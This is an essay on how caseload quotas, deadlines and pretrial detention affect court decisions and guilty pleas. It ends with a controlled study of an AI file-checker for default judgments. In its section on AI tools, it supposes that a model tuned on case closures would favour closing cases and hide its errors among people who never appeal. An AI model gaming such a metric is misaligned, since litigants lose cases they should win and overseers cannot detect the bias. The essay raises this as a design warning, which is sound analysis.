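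Chen and Nagarathinam, in *Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes*, studied 4.1 million civil and commercial cases that Croatian courts decided between 2010 and 2016. Judges closed about 60% more cases than the daily average on the second-to-last day of each month, and roughly double the average on the last day. They also took less time between the final hearing and the decision.

Parties appealed about 4.3% of decisions overall. The rate was about 0.4 percentage points higher for decisions made in the last ten days of the month, a relative increase of about 9%.

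An appeal does not prove that the judge made a mistake. A losing party appeals if the chance of winning seems worth the expense, so it may challenge a correct ruling over a large sum and accept a wrong one over a small sum. Dimitrova-Grajzl, Grajzl and colleagues (2015), in *Courts in a Transition Economy*, add that reversals are also an imperfect measure of mistakes, because a judge can avoid being reversed by anticipating what the higher court prefers. We learn little from either measure about people who never appeared in court, since they rarely appeal.

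Judges choose which cases to close at the end of the month, so those cases may have been different to begin with. Chen and Nagarathinam answer that a judge who needed points quickly would close the easy cases, which parties appeal less often, so this choice would hide a rise in appeals rather than create one. Judges also don't seem to have saved the hardest cases for the deadline, since the end-of-month decisions came sooner after the last hearing than other decisions did.

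Both replies are reasonable, but neither accounts for the mix of settlements and judgments. Parties rarely have reason to appeal a settlement, so if month-end closures included more judgments and fewer settlements, appeals would rise even if every judgment was sound. The controls that Chen and Nagarathinam list include the size of the claim, the type of case and the parties' roles, but not how the case ended.

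They also followed the profits of 248,326 companies that had been defendants. Once the case was over, profits rose by nearly half at companies with earlier rulings but hardly changed at those with month-end rulings. Profits after a month-end ruling were about a third lower than they would have been after an earlier one.

That is a surprisingly large effect for a few weeks' difference in the date of a decision. The effect held in comparisons of companies within the same courts and types of case, and the companies had followed similar trends in the year before the ruling. But a defendant's loss may be a plaintiff's gain, and lower profits don't show which of them should have won. I would put more weight on the shorter deliberation and the extra appeals, which are more directly related to the judge's own work.

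Croatia's system also scores judges on how often higher courts uphold their decisions, which was supposed to prevent this, but the monthly surge still happened. A reversal comes months or years after the ruling, if it comes at all, while the head of the court checks the points every month.

### The immigration court quota

American immigration courts decide whether the government may deport people. Their judges work for the Justice Department, which can discipline or dismiss them, so they are much less independent than federal judges. From October 1, 2018, a judge needed to complete at least 700 cases a year for a satisfactory rating, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ announces it will evaluate immigration judges*. The judge also had to have fewer than 15% of decisions sent back by the appeals board and meet at least half of six deadline benchmarks. The courts' director,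 McHenry (2018), described the purpose in an email to the judges as efficient case management that preserved "immigration judge discretion and due process".

A judge can complete a case quickly by issuing an in absentia removal order when somebody misses a hearing. The judge does not have to consider whether the person has a good claim to stay, and the person cannot appeal the order directly.

Political scientists compared the decisions 335 judges made in the year before the quota with those the same judges made in the year after. In absentia orders rose from 13.4% of hearings to 18.3%. Removal orders on the merits, in which the judge considers the person's case and rejects it, rose from 30.7% of cases to 38.8%.

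These raw figures overstate the quota's effect because the cases had also changed. To account for this, the researchers matched each decision under the quota with earlier decisions by the same judge, in the same place, on cases with the same recorded characteristics, such as nationality, language and whether the person had a lawyer. By this estimate, the quota raised in absentia orders by about 1 point and merits removals by 2.2 points. These effects are less than half the raw increases, but they still meant about 5,000 more in absentia orders and nearly 7,000 more merits removals in a year.

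The estimates held up when the researchers used only data from the two months on either side of the start date, and false start dates produced smaller effects. But matching accounts only for what the courts recorded, so a change in the strength of people's claims could still have affected the results.

The quota's effect is also hard to separate from the politics around it. The Trump administration had made deportation a central aim, and Attorney General Jeff Sessions, who ran the Justice Department, told the judges that volume was critical. Judges registered as Democrats increased their merits removals by 3.6 points, while registered Republicans showed no detectable change. Judges may have been responding to the quota of 700, to what they believed their employer wanted, or to both.

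A target for speed alone explains the in absentia orders better than the merits decisions. Granting somebody asylum completes a case just as ordering them removed does, so a judge who only wanted to reach 700 had no obvious reason to favour removal. The 15% limit may have given judges a reason, since the administration had chosen most members of the appeals board, and those members were probably more likely to uphold a removal. The study is therefore good evidence that a quota from an employer with a preferred outcome can change decisions, but weaker evidence about quotas alone. It also measured how many people judges ordered removed, but did not test how many of those orders were wrong.

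The individual quota ended on October 19, 2021. In September 2025, the courts' acting director wrote that the agency was not bringing back individual measures "at the present time" (Owen, 2025, *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures*). Owen set targets for whole courts instead. A court should complete 95% of cases within a year if the person is not in detention, and within 60 days if they are. It should also finish 95% of merits hearings on the first scheduled date.

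Owen rejected the old criticism of the quota, pointing out that judges completed an average of about 958 cases each in fiscal 2024 without one. This is a fair answer to the claim that 700 was impossible, but not to concerns about quality, because the average counts every completion equally, including in absentia orders. In The Indiana Lawyer's *Immigration courts given 'performance metrics'*, Jennifer Peyton, a judge whom the administration had dismissed that July, said that understaffed courts could not meet the new targets.

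Judges can feel pressure without a personal quota. According to NPR's *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (2026), the administration fired nearly 100 immigration judges in 2025, and the number of judges fell by about a quarter. In October 2026, EOIR, the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts, announced that the courts had completed a record of nearly 974,000 cases in the fiscal year. It also said it had cut the backlog by over 678,000 cases since January 2025 and hired more than 300 permanent judges in a year (EOIR, 2026). The announcement gave totals for the courts and mentioned no individual quota.

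Scheduling changes caused part of the increase. *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (Gonzalez and Mayes-Osterman, 2026) reported that courts had cut the notice many people receive from about six months to little more than a month. Judges were also holding more "mega" hearings, with over 50 cases in a day. The share of people who missed their hearings rose from about 20% in January 2025 to 40% in June 2026, and monthly deportation orders rose from almost 33,000 to about 79,000. One man missed a hearing in Seattle because he had broken both legs in an accident, and the judge ordered him removed.

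The Justice Department replied that delay harms immigrants with valid claims, and that judges were still handling cases fairly. Delay does harm these immigrants, but a faster hearing doesn't help those who can't attend it. The figures show how a court can close many more cases without its judges deciding more claims. They don't prove that short notice caused all the missed hearings, since people may also have stayed away for other reasons, such as fear of arrest.

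### Faster courts without worse decisions

The best evidence that a deadline need not damage decisions comes from Senegal. In 2013, the government gave judges four months to finish the pre-trial stage of civil and commercial cases, in which the parties assemble their evidence. Judges also gained the power to reject a badly prepared case at its first hearing and to put more pressure on stalling parties. They faced no penalty for missing the deadline.

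Kondylis and Stein (2018), in *The Speed of Justice*, followed 5,297 cases in the main court in Dakar. The court's six chambers adopted the reform at different times, so if a change followed adoption in each chamber, the reform probably caused it. The pre-trial stage, which had averaged about 157 days, became 42.9 days shorter. Cases had about two fewer pre-trial hearings, and judges became more likely to set strict deadlines when a party asked for more time.

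The researchers checked several measures for a loss of quality. Judges did not send more cases back for lack of evidence or postpone more decisions. Their written reasons were no shorter and cited as many articles of law, and the parties were no more likely to say that they would appeal. Judges also did not take longer over their final decisions, as they might have if the deadline had only moved work to a later stage.

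The study's main weakness is that most of its quality measures do not cover the cases that judges rejected at the first hearing under their new power. These made up about 17% of cases and never reached a final decision. If a judge wrongly turned away a plaintiff who had a good claim but poor paperwork, the study would have counted the case as quick and probably missed the harm. Without the rejected cases, the time saved falls to 24 days, and the estimate is less certain.

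In Bulgaria, Dimitrova-Grajzl and colleagues used each district court's caseload and number of judges to predict how many cases it would close in a year, then compared the years above the prediction with the years below it. The number of appeals did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The more productive years had fewer appeals in large courts and slightly more in small courts.

This is weaker support for targets than it may seem. The prediction explained more than 99% of the variation in output, so the "more productive" years were only slightly more productive than predicted, and such a small increase is unlikely to cause a visible loss of quality. The study also compared ordinary years and did not test a quota. The earlier research it reviews is mixed. More productive courts in the Spanish region of Andalusia had fewer reversals, while in Slovenia the relationship depended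 on the type of court. Well-run courts may be both faster and more accurate than badly run ones, so these comparisons don't show how ordering a court to work faster would affect its decisions.

### What judges do with more time

Dimitrova-Grajzl and colleagues also found that when a Bulgarian court's caseload rose by 10%, its output rose by about 10%. Judges can evidently work faster when they have more to do. They might be giving up leisure, in which case a heavier workload doesn't harm litigants, or taking less care over each case.

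Some evidence on this comes from Israel, where in 2012 the government appointed six senior registrars, who have the powers of a judge in small civil cases, to two of the country's six districts. It chose those districts because the location of their court buildings was convenient for evening hearings. The caseload of each civil judge there fell by an estimated 14%, while judges elsewhere saw little change.

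*Manna from Heaven for Judges* (Engel and Weinshall, 2020) compared 2,085 small claims from before and after the appointments. Small claims suited this comparison because the courts assign them more or less at random and the parties almost never have lawyers. The study excluded cases the new registrars decided, so it showed what the existing judges did with their extra time.

The judges heard witnesses more often, decided more claims on the merits and fewer by summary judgment, and wrote fuller opinions. Plaintiffs became at least 18% more likely to win everything they asked for, and recovered a larger share of the money they claimed.

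The study cannot show directly that the new outcomes were more accurate. Only two of the sampled cases were appealed, and because only two districts were affected, something else could have changed in both. But if the claims were similar and the results differed, at least one set of judges was getting some of them wrong, more likely the busier judges, who heard less evidence.

The extra attention in Israel helped plaintiffs, though in an uncontested debt case it would more likely help the defendant. Taking more care over a case therefore doesn't always favour defendants, and a tool that checks files thoroughly will sometimes help the plaintiff.

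### When speed costs quality

Where the saved time came from helps explain the results. In Dakar, much of it came from hearings at which little happened because one party was not ready. A judge can refuse a fourth postponement without thinking less about the case, so c₁₂ in Petkun's model was probably close to zero. In Croatia, judges saved time between the last hearing and the decision, when they weigh the evidence and write their reasons, so working faster left less time for careful work.

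A court with a lot of waste can therefore speed up for a while with little harm to its decisions. Malaysia cut its backlog by about half in two years under quotas for its courts, according to Chen and Nagarathinam. Once the waste is gone, judges can meet a stricter target only by cutting something else. A 14% reduction in workload changed how the Israeli judges decided cases, which suggests that they already had no waste left to cut.

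The effect of a target also depends on whether a judge can close a case without examining it. Croatian judges still had to write a decision, and the appeal rate rose only slightly. An immigration judge can complete a case in minutes if the person is absent, and a debt court can do the same with a default judgment. Targets are more dangerous in these courts because nobody contests the quickest closures.

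The form of the target also matters. Senegal's deadline came with new powers and no penalties, so a judge could still give a difficult case more time. Croatia's monthly checks gave judges a reason to hurry at the same point every month. Chen and Nagarathinam suggest assessing judges over a rolling period, giving complex cases more weight, and reviewing decisions made close to a deadline.

### What carries over to an AI tool

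None of these studies involved AI, so applying them to a court's AI tool is inference. A language model does not hope for promotion or get tired at the end of the month, but developers can tune it by rewarding some outputs over others, and a court can choose between models by comparing their results. If developers and the court measure only how many cases are closed, the resulting model will probably favour closing cases, for the same reason that Petkun's judge favours speed.

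Suppose a court tests two versions of a file checker on 1,000 requests for default judgment, 50 of which concern expired debts. Version A flags all 50, along with 50 valid claims by mistake. If each flag takes a staff attorney five minutes to resolve, Version A adds 500 minutes of work. Version B flags only ten requests, all correctly, and adds 50 minutes. A court that ranked the versions by requests completed per hour would choose Version B. Up to 40 people could then lose cases they should have won, even though nobody had told the tool to ignore expired debts.

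AI could also reduce the conflict between speed and care, since a file checker does much of the reading. But somebody still has to act on what the tool finds, so a court under pressure would have more reason to limit what the tool reports than what it reads.

If an AI model were tuned to close cases, its errors might be harder to notice than the errors in Croatia were. Chen and Nagarathinam could compare rushed decisions with ordinary ones because judges hurried only at some times. The model would probably have the same bias in every case, so there would be no ordinary decisions for comparison.

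Adding a penalty for reversals would help only when somebody appeals. The immigration quota included a limit on reversals, but it could do little about in absentia orders, which people cannot appeal directly. A tool scored on closures and reversals could even get its best score if its mistakes fell mainly on people who never come to court.

A better check would be for experienced staff to read a random sample of closed files, including uncontested ones, without a time limit and without seeing the tool's output. If the Los Angeles court sampled 300 of its default requests each year and spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take 100 hours, about a fifth of the time that an extra minute on every request would add.

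## Why defendants plead guilty and how speed matters

A guilty plea can close a criminal case in minutes, as a default judgment can close a debt case, but a plea requires the defendant's agreement. Somebody in jail awaiting trial may be better off pleading guilty to a crime they did not commit, so that agreement is not necessarily good evidence of guilt.

### When a plea is worth taking

The standard model of plea bargaining compares the certain sentence in a plea offer with the uncertain outcome of a trial. If p is the chance of conviction at trial and S is the sentence that would follow, the expected sentence is p × S, the average result if the same trial took place many times. Abrams, in *Trial Penalty on Trial*, explains expected value with a card game that pays $1 for a club, $2 for a spade, $3 for a diamond and $4 for a heart. A random card is worth $2.50 on average, although no card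 pays that amount. A defendant with a 50% chance of a ten-year sentence has an expected sentence of five years and, according to the model, should accept any offer below that.

Suppose an innocent man is in jail on a theft charge because he cannot pay bail. He has a 10% chance of being convicted and sentenced to 12 months, so his expected sentence is 1.2 months. The trial is two months away. The prosecutor offers him a sentence equal to the time he has already spent in jail, so he could plead guilty and go home today.

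If he waits and the court acquits him, he will have spent another two months in jail. If it convicts him, he will serve 12 months from today, assuming that the wait counts towards the sentence. His average time in jail is therefore:

(0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 12) = 3 months

The defendant loses three months on average by fighting the charge and none by pleading guilty. Better evidence would help him little, because even a certain acquittal would take two months.

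This sum leaves out the effects of a conviction after his release. Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2016), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, point out that even a conviction for a misdemeanour, a less serious crime, can lead to deportation, the loss of child custody, and difficulty finding work or housing. He may also be supervised after release. In Philadelphia's Court of Common Pleas, probation terms in negotiated pleas averaged about 32 months, according to the Urban Institute's *Prosecutorial Discretion and Decisionmaking in Plea Bargaining in Philadelphia* (2022).

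Let C be the cost of a conviction, measured as the number of months in jail he would accept to avoid it. He bears this cost for certain if he pleads guilty, but only with probability p if he goes to trial. If W is the number of months he would wait in jail, pleading guilty is the better choice when:

C < W + pS / (1 − p)

In the example, the right-hand side is about 3.3 months. If the defendant were free on bail, W would be zero and the right-hand side would be about 1.3 months. A man who would spend two months in jail to avoid a criminal record should therefore fight the charge if he is free and plead guilty if he is in jail. Each extra month of waiting in jail raises the right-hand side by a month, however weak the evidence against him.

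A faster court could help a defendant held in jail by trying him sooner. But an acquittal and a guilty plea each count as one closed case, and the plea takes far less of the judge's time. A court can therefore improve its figures without bringing his trial forward, and waiting in jail makes him more likely to plead guilty.

Real defendants do not calculate so exactly. *Bargaining for Freedom*, a dissertation of four studies on plea decisions, found that the chance of conviction and the delay before trial both influenced people's choices. *Plea Bargaining's Uncertainty Problem* (Bellin, 2023) describes a man in jail who pleaded guilty to get out even though his lawyer expected to win.

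Jail also reduces people's income. Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*, estimated that a person who spends three days in jail before trial loses an average of $29,000 in earnings and benefits over their working life. They caution that the underlying estimates are noisy. The figure includes the effects of any convictions that detention leads to, so it does not show whether the man in the example would lose more by staying in jail or by pleading guilty. He might lose his job, if he has one, while he waits, but a conviction could make it harder to get another.

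### What detention does to guilty pleas

The $29,000 figure relies on an earlier study by Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang, which compared defendants who got strict bail judges with those who got lenient ones in Philadelphia and Miami. The courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so the two groups are much alike, except that more defendants with strict judges stay in jail. Across more than 420,000 defendants, release reduced the chance of a conviction by 14 percentage points, according to the American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018). Most of that reduction came from a 10.8-point fall in guilty pleas.

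This method measures the effect only on defendants about whom judges disagree, not on those whom every judge would detain, such as many people accused of murder. But the disputed cases are the ones that a change in bail policy would probably affect.

Heaton and colleagues studied 380,689 misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas, where more than half of misdemeanour defendants stayed in jail before trial. Courts convicted detained defendants 23.6 percentage points more often than released ones. Some of this gap existed because the two groups differed. When the researchers compared people with the same bail amount and similar charges, criminal records and neighbourhoods, the gap fell to 14 points. Nearly all of the remaining gap came from guilty pleas, which were 25% more common among people in jail.

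Detained defendants might still have differed from released ones in ways the records did not show, so Heaton and colleagues also compared defendants by the day of their bail hearing. Defendants with Thursday hearings have a weekend coming up, when relatives are free to bring the money and many have just been paid. Average bail was $2,297 on both Tuesdays and Thursdays, but 44.2% of the Thursday defendants got out before trial, compared with 40.6% of the Tuesday defendants. This comparison suggested that detention raised guilty pleas by about 23 percentage points, with a margin of error from roughly 8 to 39. Since the difference in release rates was small, even a slight hidden difference between Tuesday and Thursday defendants could have distorted the result, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

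Estimates of the size of the effect vary. Stevenson's *Distortion of Justice* (2016) put the effect on guilty pleas in Philadelphia at 5.3 points, about half of what the larger study found there and in Miami. In Harris County, the effect on convictions shrank from 14 points to 4.2 when the researchers also accounted for whether the defendant had a court-appointed lawyer. They preferred the larger figure because judges granted 90% of detained defendants' requests for a lawyer but only 44% of released defendants' requests, so released people with appointed lawyers were probably poorer than average, which would make the groups less comparable.

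Harris County later reformed its bail system to release most people accused of minor offences. Guilty pleas fell by 15% and releases within 24 hours rose by 13%, according to Arnold Ventures' *Cops and Conservatives Backed This Texas Bail Reform*. The direction of these changes fits the earlier research, but the extra quick releases alone seem too few to explain the fall in pleas. On the 2016 estimates, even 13 more releases for every 100 defendants would prevent only about two guilty pleas.

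None of these studies shows how many of the additional guilty pleas came from innocent people. Some may have come from guilty people who, if released, could have entered treatment or repaid the victim and so persuaded the prosecutor to drop the charge. Still, the pattern across offences suggests that some of the pleas were unreliable. In Harris County, detention raised convictions by 21.5 percentage points for assault, where the case may depend on witnesses, but by only 3.4 points for drunk driving, probably because an alcohol test usually decides the case. The effect was also about twice as large for people who had never been charged before as for those who had.

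In Harris County, the median time to a first judgment was three days for people in jail and 125 days for people on bail. A court that judged efficiency only by how quickly cases end would conclude that detention is very efficient.

### Innocent people who plead guilty

Researchers can rarely count false guilty pleas because a plea usually ends the search for evidence. In *The Innocent Defendant's Dilemma*, Dervan and Edkins (2013) therefore created a situation in which they knew who was guilty. They asked college students to solve some logic problems with a partner and others alone. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and, in half the sessions, asked the student for help with a problem each was supposed to solve alone. Students who helped broke the rules.

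The researcher then accused the students of cheating, whether or not they had, and offered them a deal. If they admitted cheating, they would lose their compensation for taking part. If they refused, the case would go to an academic review board, which could also make them take an ethics course. The researcher told them that the board found 80% to 90% of students guilty. About 89% of the guilty students and 56% of the innocent ones took the deal.

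The experiment shows that people will admit to something they have not done when a denial seems risky and inconvenient, but not how often defendants do so. The students may have been more willing to give in than defendants are because they risked far less than a criminal record, or less willing because they were not in jail. The board's supposed conviction rate was also 85%, at which an innocent student should accept almost any discount under the standard model, so the result is a poor guide to what people do when they have a 10% chance of conviction.

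Innocent students did refuse the deal much more often than guilty ones. The later studies in *Bargaining for Freedom* also found that innocence influenced people's decisions, as did a lawyer's advice. In *The Innocence Effect*, Gazal-Ayal and Tor (2012) argue that innocent people often turn down offers that guilty people in the same position would accept. On this view, both critics and supporters of plea bargaining exaggerate how often innocent people plead guilty.

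Some innocent people have pleaded guilty. The British legal charity JUSTICE (2025) cites the Post Office prosecutions as a warning about what happens without proper oversight. The Post Office prosecuted many of the people who ran its branches over shortfalls that existed only in its faulty accounting software. One of them, Jo Hamilton, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021.

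The Urban Institute surveyed 65 prosecutors for *An Exploration of Prosecutorial Discretion in Plea Bargaining in Philadelphia*, and nearly half thought that innocent people sometimes or often plead guilty. This is only opinion, but prosecutors have little reason to exaggerate the problem. Defendants' own accounts are harder to find. *In the Shadows*, a research review from the Vera Institute, notes that most data on plea bargaining come from police, courts, prosecutors and jails, and show little about why defendants give up a trial.

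### The trial penalty

The trial penalty is the extra punishment a defendant risks by going to trial instead of accepting a plea offer. Bellin gives the example of Weldon Angelos, who turned down an offer of 15 years for drug and gun charges and received 55 years after a trial. Johnson, in *Trials and Tribulations*, reports that sentences after trial are typically 15% to 60% longer than those after a plea.

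Those figures cover only convicted defendants. If a plea would bring 10 months and a conviction at trial would bring 16, the penalty is 60%. But if courts acquit four in ten such defendants, the expected sentence at trial is 9.6 months, slightly less than the plea sentence. Abrams had already challenged the usual account by counting acquittals as sentences of zero. In that study, the expected sentence was shorter for defendants who went to trial than for those who pleaded guilty.

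Another difficulty is that researchers usually know which offers defendants accepted but not which they rejected. Abrams, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A (Plea) Offer You Can Refuse*, collected the first offers in 23,000 felony cases in Philadelphia from 2012 to 2017. On average, defendants who rejected these offers eventually received shorter sentences than they had been offered, even among those who lost at trial.

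The finding contradicts the idea that rejecting an offer generally leads to a longer sentence, but it doesn't mean that defendants can safely refuse every offer. Prosecutors may improve on a first offer, and the Urban Institute found that when Philadelphia prosecutors changed an offer, they usually made it more lenient. If a defendant rejects four years and later accepts two, the case doesn't show what would have happened at trial. Defendants may also be more likely to reject offers that are unusually harsh for their case. And some defendants do much worse than the average, such as Angelos, whose sentence after trial was 40 years longer than the offer.

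Abrams and colleagues also show that using accepted offers to estimate what other defendants rejected can misstate the size of the trial penalty and even its direction. An AI tool trained only on accepted pleas could make the same mistake, and might frighten a client into a bad deal. They also found that Black defendants received first offers with longer sentences than other defendants did, even after accounting for detailed case differences, and especially if they were in jail. A prosecutor's tool that suggested offers based on past ones would probably repeat this disparity.

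### The case for plea bargaining

Plea bargains can help defendants as well as courts. They replace a risk with a known punishment, often bring a shorter sentence than a conviction at trial would, and end the case sooner. In Judicature's *Plea Bargains* (2023), a discussion among scholars and lawyers, Bellin argues that the useful question is what to compare pleas with. Many defence lawyers know that an offer is better than anything their client is likely to get at trial.

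John Flynn, then the district attorney in Buffalo, New York, described a man police had found with a gun he had not used. Because the man had two earlier convictions, he faced 15 years to life. Flynn thought this was ridiculous and offered a much lower charge. The bargain clearly helped the man, but only because the law was so harsh. Another participant, the law professor Carissa Hessick, had found that state legislators were told they could safely vote for overly broad criminal laws because prosecutors would use discretion in plea bargaining.

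Guilty pleas can benefit victims too. Erin Blondel, a former sex crimes prosecutor, pointed out that a trial may require victims to testify in front of their attacker. If every case went to trial, prosecutors might have to drop more cases because victims could not face testifying. Fair and Just Prosecution (2022), a reform group, also accepts that negotiated pleas can spare victims and defendants some of the harm of a prosecution, though it wants stronger safeguards.

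Pleas could even help separate guilty people from innocent ones. Suppose two defendants are free on bail and each faces 12 months if convicted. The guilty one has an 80% chance of conviction and so an expected sentence of 9.6 months, while the innocent one has a 10% chance and an expected sentence of 1.2 months. If the prosecutor offers both six months, then under the model only the guilty one will accept.

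This sorting fails when the offer is immediate release from jail, because the innocent and the guilty defendant would both spend less time in jail by accepting. It can also fail if the innocent defendant is more afraid of risk. Somebody who has never broken the law may well be more cautious than somebody who has, and so more willing to accept a bad offer to avoid a worse result. *Guilt and Guilty Pleas* uses formal models to study how defendants' attitudes to risk, and prosecutors' career interest in winning trials, affect who pleads guilty.

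Flynn also argues that courts would shut down without pleas. Hessick answers with a study of Philadelphia in the early 1980s, when prosecutors showed little interest in bargaining. About 44% of defendants still pleaded guilty, but more than half had a trial, usually a short one before a judge, and some were acquitted. The system was not ideal, because judges gave harsher sentences to defendants who insisted on a jury. But Philadelphia's experience shows that a busy court can examine far more cases than most American courts now do.

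### Who gains from a quick plea

Judges have their own reasons to want pleas. Bellin observes that judges' superiors assess them partly on their backlogs. Flynn said that New York has "standards and goals" for how long a case may stay open, and that a judge who misses them "gets in trouble with their chief". A judge who must decide whether a plea is voluntary may therefore benefit from accepting it.

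A judge could reduce the pressure on a detained defendant without abolishing plea bargaining. Hessick suggests that if a prosecutor offers a sentence of time served, the judge could release the defendant and postpone accepting the plea. In the model, this sets W to zero. The defendant would then decide at home, and the court could still close the case a few weeks later if the offer was fair.

A plea procedure saves time mainly if it lets the court skip work. China piloted one in 18 cities from 2016 to 2018, offering leniency to defendants who cooperated, and then extended it nationwide. Chinese courts still had a duty to establish the facts. *Plea Bargaining Beyond Common Law*, a student thesis (Chen, 2026), compared over 300,000 observations from court judgments on dangerous driving, theft and intentional injury in cities with and without the pilot. It found no evidence that the reform broadly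 shortened sentences or time in court. The clearest change was that more people convicted of intentional injury received suspended sentences.

One explanation is that American pleas are fast because nobody has to examine the evidence afterwards, whereas in China somebody still did. But Chen measured only the court stage, so the reform could have saved prosecutors time earlier. Courts may also have already been handling these common offences quickly before the reform.

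### Lawyers without time to read the file

A defendant can judge a plea offer only if someone has looked at the evidence. A lawyer who has not watched the shop's security video might put the chance of conviction in the first example at 50% instead of 10%. The man's expected sentence would then appear to be six months instead of 1.2, and a four-month offer would look generous even if he were free on bail.

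Public defenders, whom the government pays to represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, often have too many clients to avoid such mistakes. For the National Public Defense Workload Study (2023), a panel of 33 experienced defence lawyers estimated that a minor misdemeanour should take an average of 13.8 hours and a low-level felony 35 hours. A lawyer who worked 2,080 hours a year, with no time for training or administration, could handle about 150 such misdemeanours. The older national standard, from 1973, allowed 400, or 5.2 hours each.

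These figures are the panel's judgment of what good work requires, and the study did not test how clients fared when their lawyers had less time. But lawyers clearly could not spend 13.8 hours on most of the Harris County cases that ended within three days. *In the Shadows* describes research suggesting that heavy caseloads can make a defender's help perfunctory. AI tools that read files for defenders could give them some more time for each client, provided that they don't use the time saved to take on more clients.

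More time would not help if the evidence had not arrived. Elana Fogel, a former federal public defender, told Judicature that prosecutors often make offers before they have received all the evidence from the police. They may also withhold some of it. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose, before a plea, evidence that would undermine a witness's credibility. New Jersey's courts require this disclosure, and some federal judges will not accept a plea until the prosecution has handed over its evidence.

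An AI tool assessing a plea offer would have the same gap in its evidence. It should list what is missing, because a confident estimate from an incomplete file could be worse than none. If its estimates also favoured the prosecution, a busy defender might not have time to notice.

### Convictions on paper in England and Wales

Since 2015, the Single Justice Procedure in England and Wales has let one magistrate decide a minor case from the papers, with a legal adviser but without the prosecutor or defendant present. Typical offences are speeding and watching television without a licence. The defendant receives a notice by post and has 21 days to plead guilty, plead not guilty or ask for a hearing. If the defendant doesn't reply, the magistrate can convict without a plea, on the prosecution's written evidence.

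The offences do not carry prison sentences, so defendants face a different pressure from people in jail. Somebody who pleads guilty early usually gets a third off the fine and doesn't have to take a day off work for a hearing. An innocent person facing a small fine might reasonably decide that a defence is not worth the trouble. Somebody who never opened the letter has made no such decision, and is in much the same position as the debtor in Los Angeles.

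Magistrates can miss an error even when it affects every file. In August 2024, the Chief Magistrate for England and Wales ruled that train companies had used the procedure to prosecute passengers for fare offences that the law did not let them prosecute that way. Magistrates had dealt with about 74,000 such cases. An AI checker could have caught the mistake in the first file, but only if it checked whether the company had the power to use the procedure as well as whether the file was complete.

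Defendants can also send a letter explaining their circumstances, such as an illness that made them forget to pay. But the prosecutor, who could drop the case, may never see it. The Magistrates' Association's *Magistrates back reforms to the regulation of private prosecutors* calls for prosecutors to read every plea and letter first and consider whether the prosecution is still in the public interest. The Ministry of Justice consulted on a similar requirement in 2025, after what The Justice Gap describes as a long campaign by the journalist Tristan Kirk. In June 2026, more than a year after the consultation closed, an MP was still asking when the government would respond, according to Parallel Parliament's *Private Prosecutions* (2026).

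Reading all the letters would take prosecutors longer, and they would withdraw some cases without a conviction. Those withdrawals would not lower the court's clearance rate. The extra work would fall mainly on prosecutors, who can currently obtain a conviction without reading the defendant's explanation.

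## Controlled tests of AI on court work

An AI tool can read every page of a file that a busy attorney or magistrate has to skim, but this helps only if its findings are accurate and the people who receive them catch the errors. Researchers have begun to test both in controlled studies. The test most relevant to conflicts between courts and litigants concerns the default judgment requests in Los Angeles.

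### Errors in granted default judgments

Worledge and colleagues first checked how often the Los Angeles court had made mistakes in these cases. They took 188 lawsuits that debt buyers filed in 2023 and 2024, all ending in default judgments. Three law students independently reviewed each file against seven legal requirements, and the researchers treated the majority view on each requirement as correct.

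By this standard, the court should have refused 4% of the judgments, for instance because the claim had expired or essential evidence was missing. In 10% of the cases, the creditor's request did not match its original complaint, and the court should have reduced the award. In 32%, the court should have required the creditor to correct its papers first. One file can contain several kinds of error, so these percentages may overlap.

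At up to 30,000 requests a year, a 4% error rate would mean as many as 1,200 judgments that the court should not have entered. This extrapolates from only seven or eight files, so the true number could easily be half or double that. The reviewers also disagreed in 12% of comparisons about whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time.

About half of the files came from a random sample of requests, so the court could have refused some. It refused none on any of the grounds the researchers checked, although six had defects serious enough for refusal.

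### How the assistant cites the file

The researchers' file checker, called the Default Assistant, reads about 55 pages per case, some of them scanned images. It converts the pages to text and, for each requirement, retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then picks out quotations and tables that bear on the requirement. Ordinary software searches the original file for each one and discards any it cannot find.

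The model then writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining passages. The reviewer can open the original page and see the passage highlighted. Worledge and colleagues chose this order because earlier research had found that models make fewer unsupported claims if they gather evidence before they write.

The software check guarantees only that a quoted passage exists. The model may still have misread the passage or missed a relevant page. If the assistant does not retrieve the page containing a payment record, the reviewer may never learn of the record, although the researchers found that such failures were rare in the files they used for development.

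The citations are also meant to limit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Worledge and colleagues review earlier studies in which explanations of a model's reasoning made people more likely to accept its mistakes, while explanations that pointed to evidence could make them less likely to. This is plausible because a wrong explanation can still sound convincing, but anyone can compare a highlighted date with the date in the recommendation. Worledge and colleagues also describe another experiment, in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI help. Highlighted passages cut the students' time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

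### The trial with law students

To test the assistant, the researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, which one of the court's research attorneys helped design. They then randomly assigned the students to two rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups had the same files and checklist of requirements, but only one saw the assistant's recommendations and citations.

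Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and were 25.9% faster. The assistant helped most where a reviewer had to search many pages for one fact. Accuracy on the last payment date and the time limit rose from 78% to 88%, and review time fell by about a third. Accuracy barely changed on whether the amount requested matched the complaint.

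The overall accuracy figure reflects two kinds of error. Rejecting a sound request harms the creditor, and approving a defective one harms the debtor. When the researchers counted only defects serious enough for refusal, students correctly accepted 91% of sound requests with the assistant, compared with 82% without it. Students should have refused judgment in only 11 reviews, and they caught the defect in nine of them with the assistant and in eight without it.

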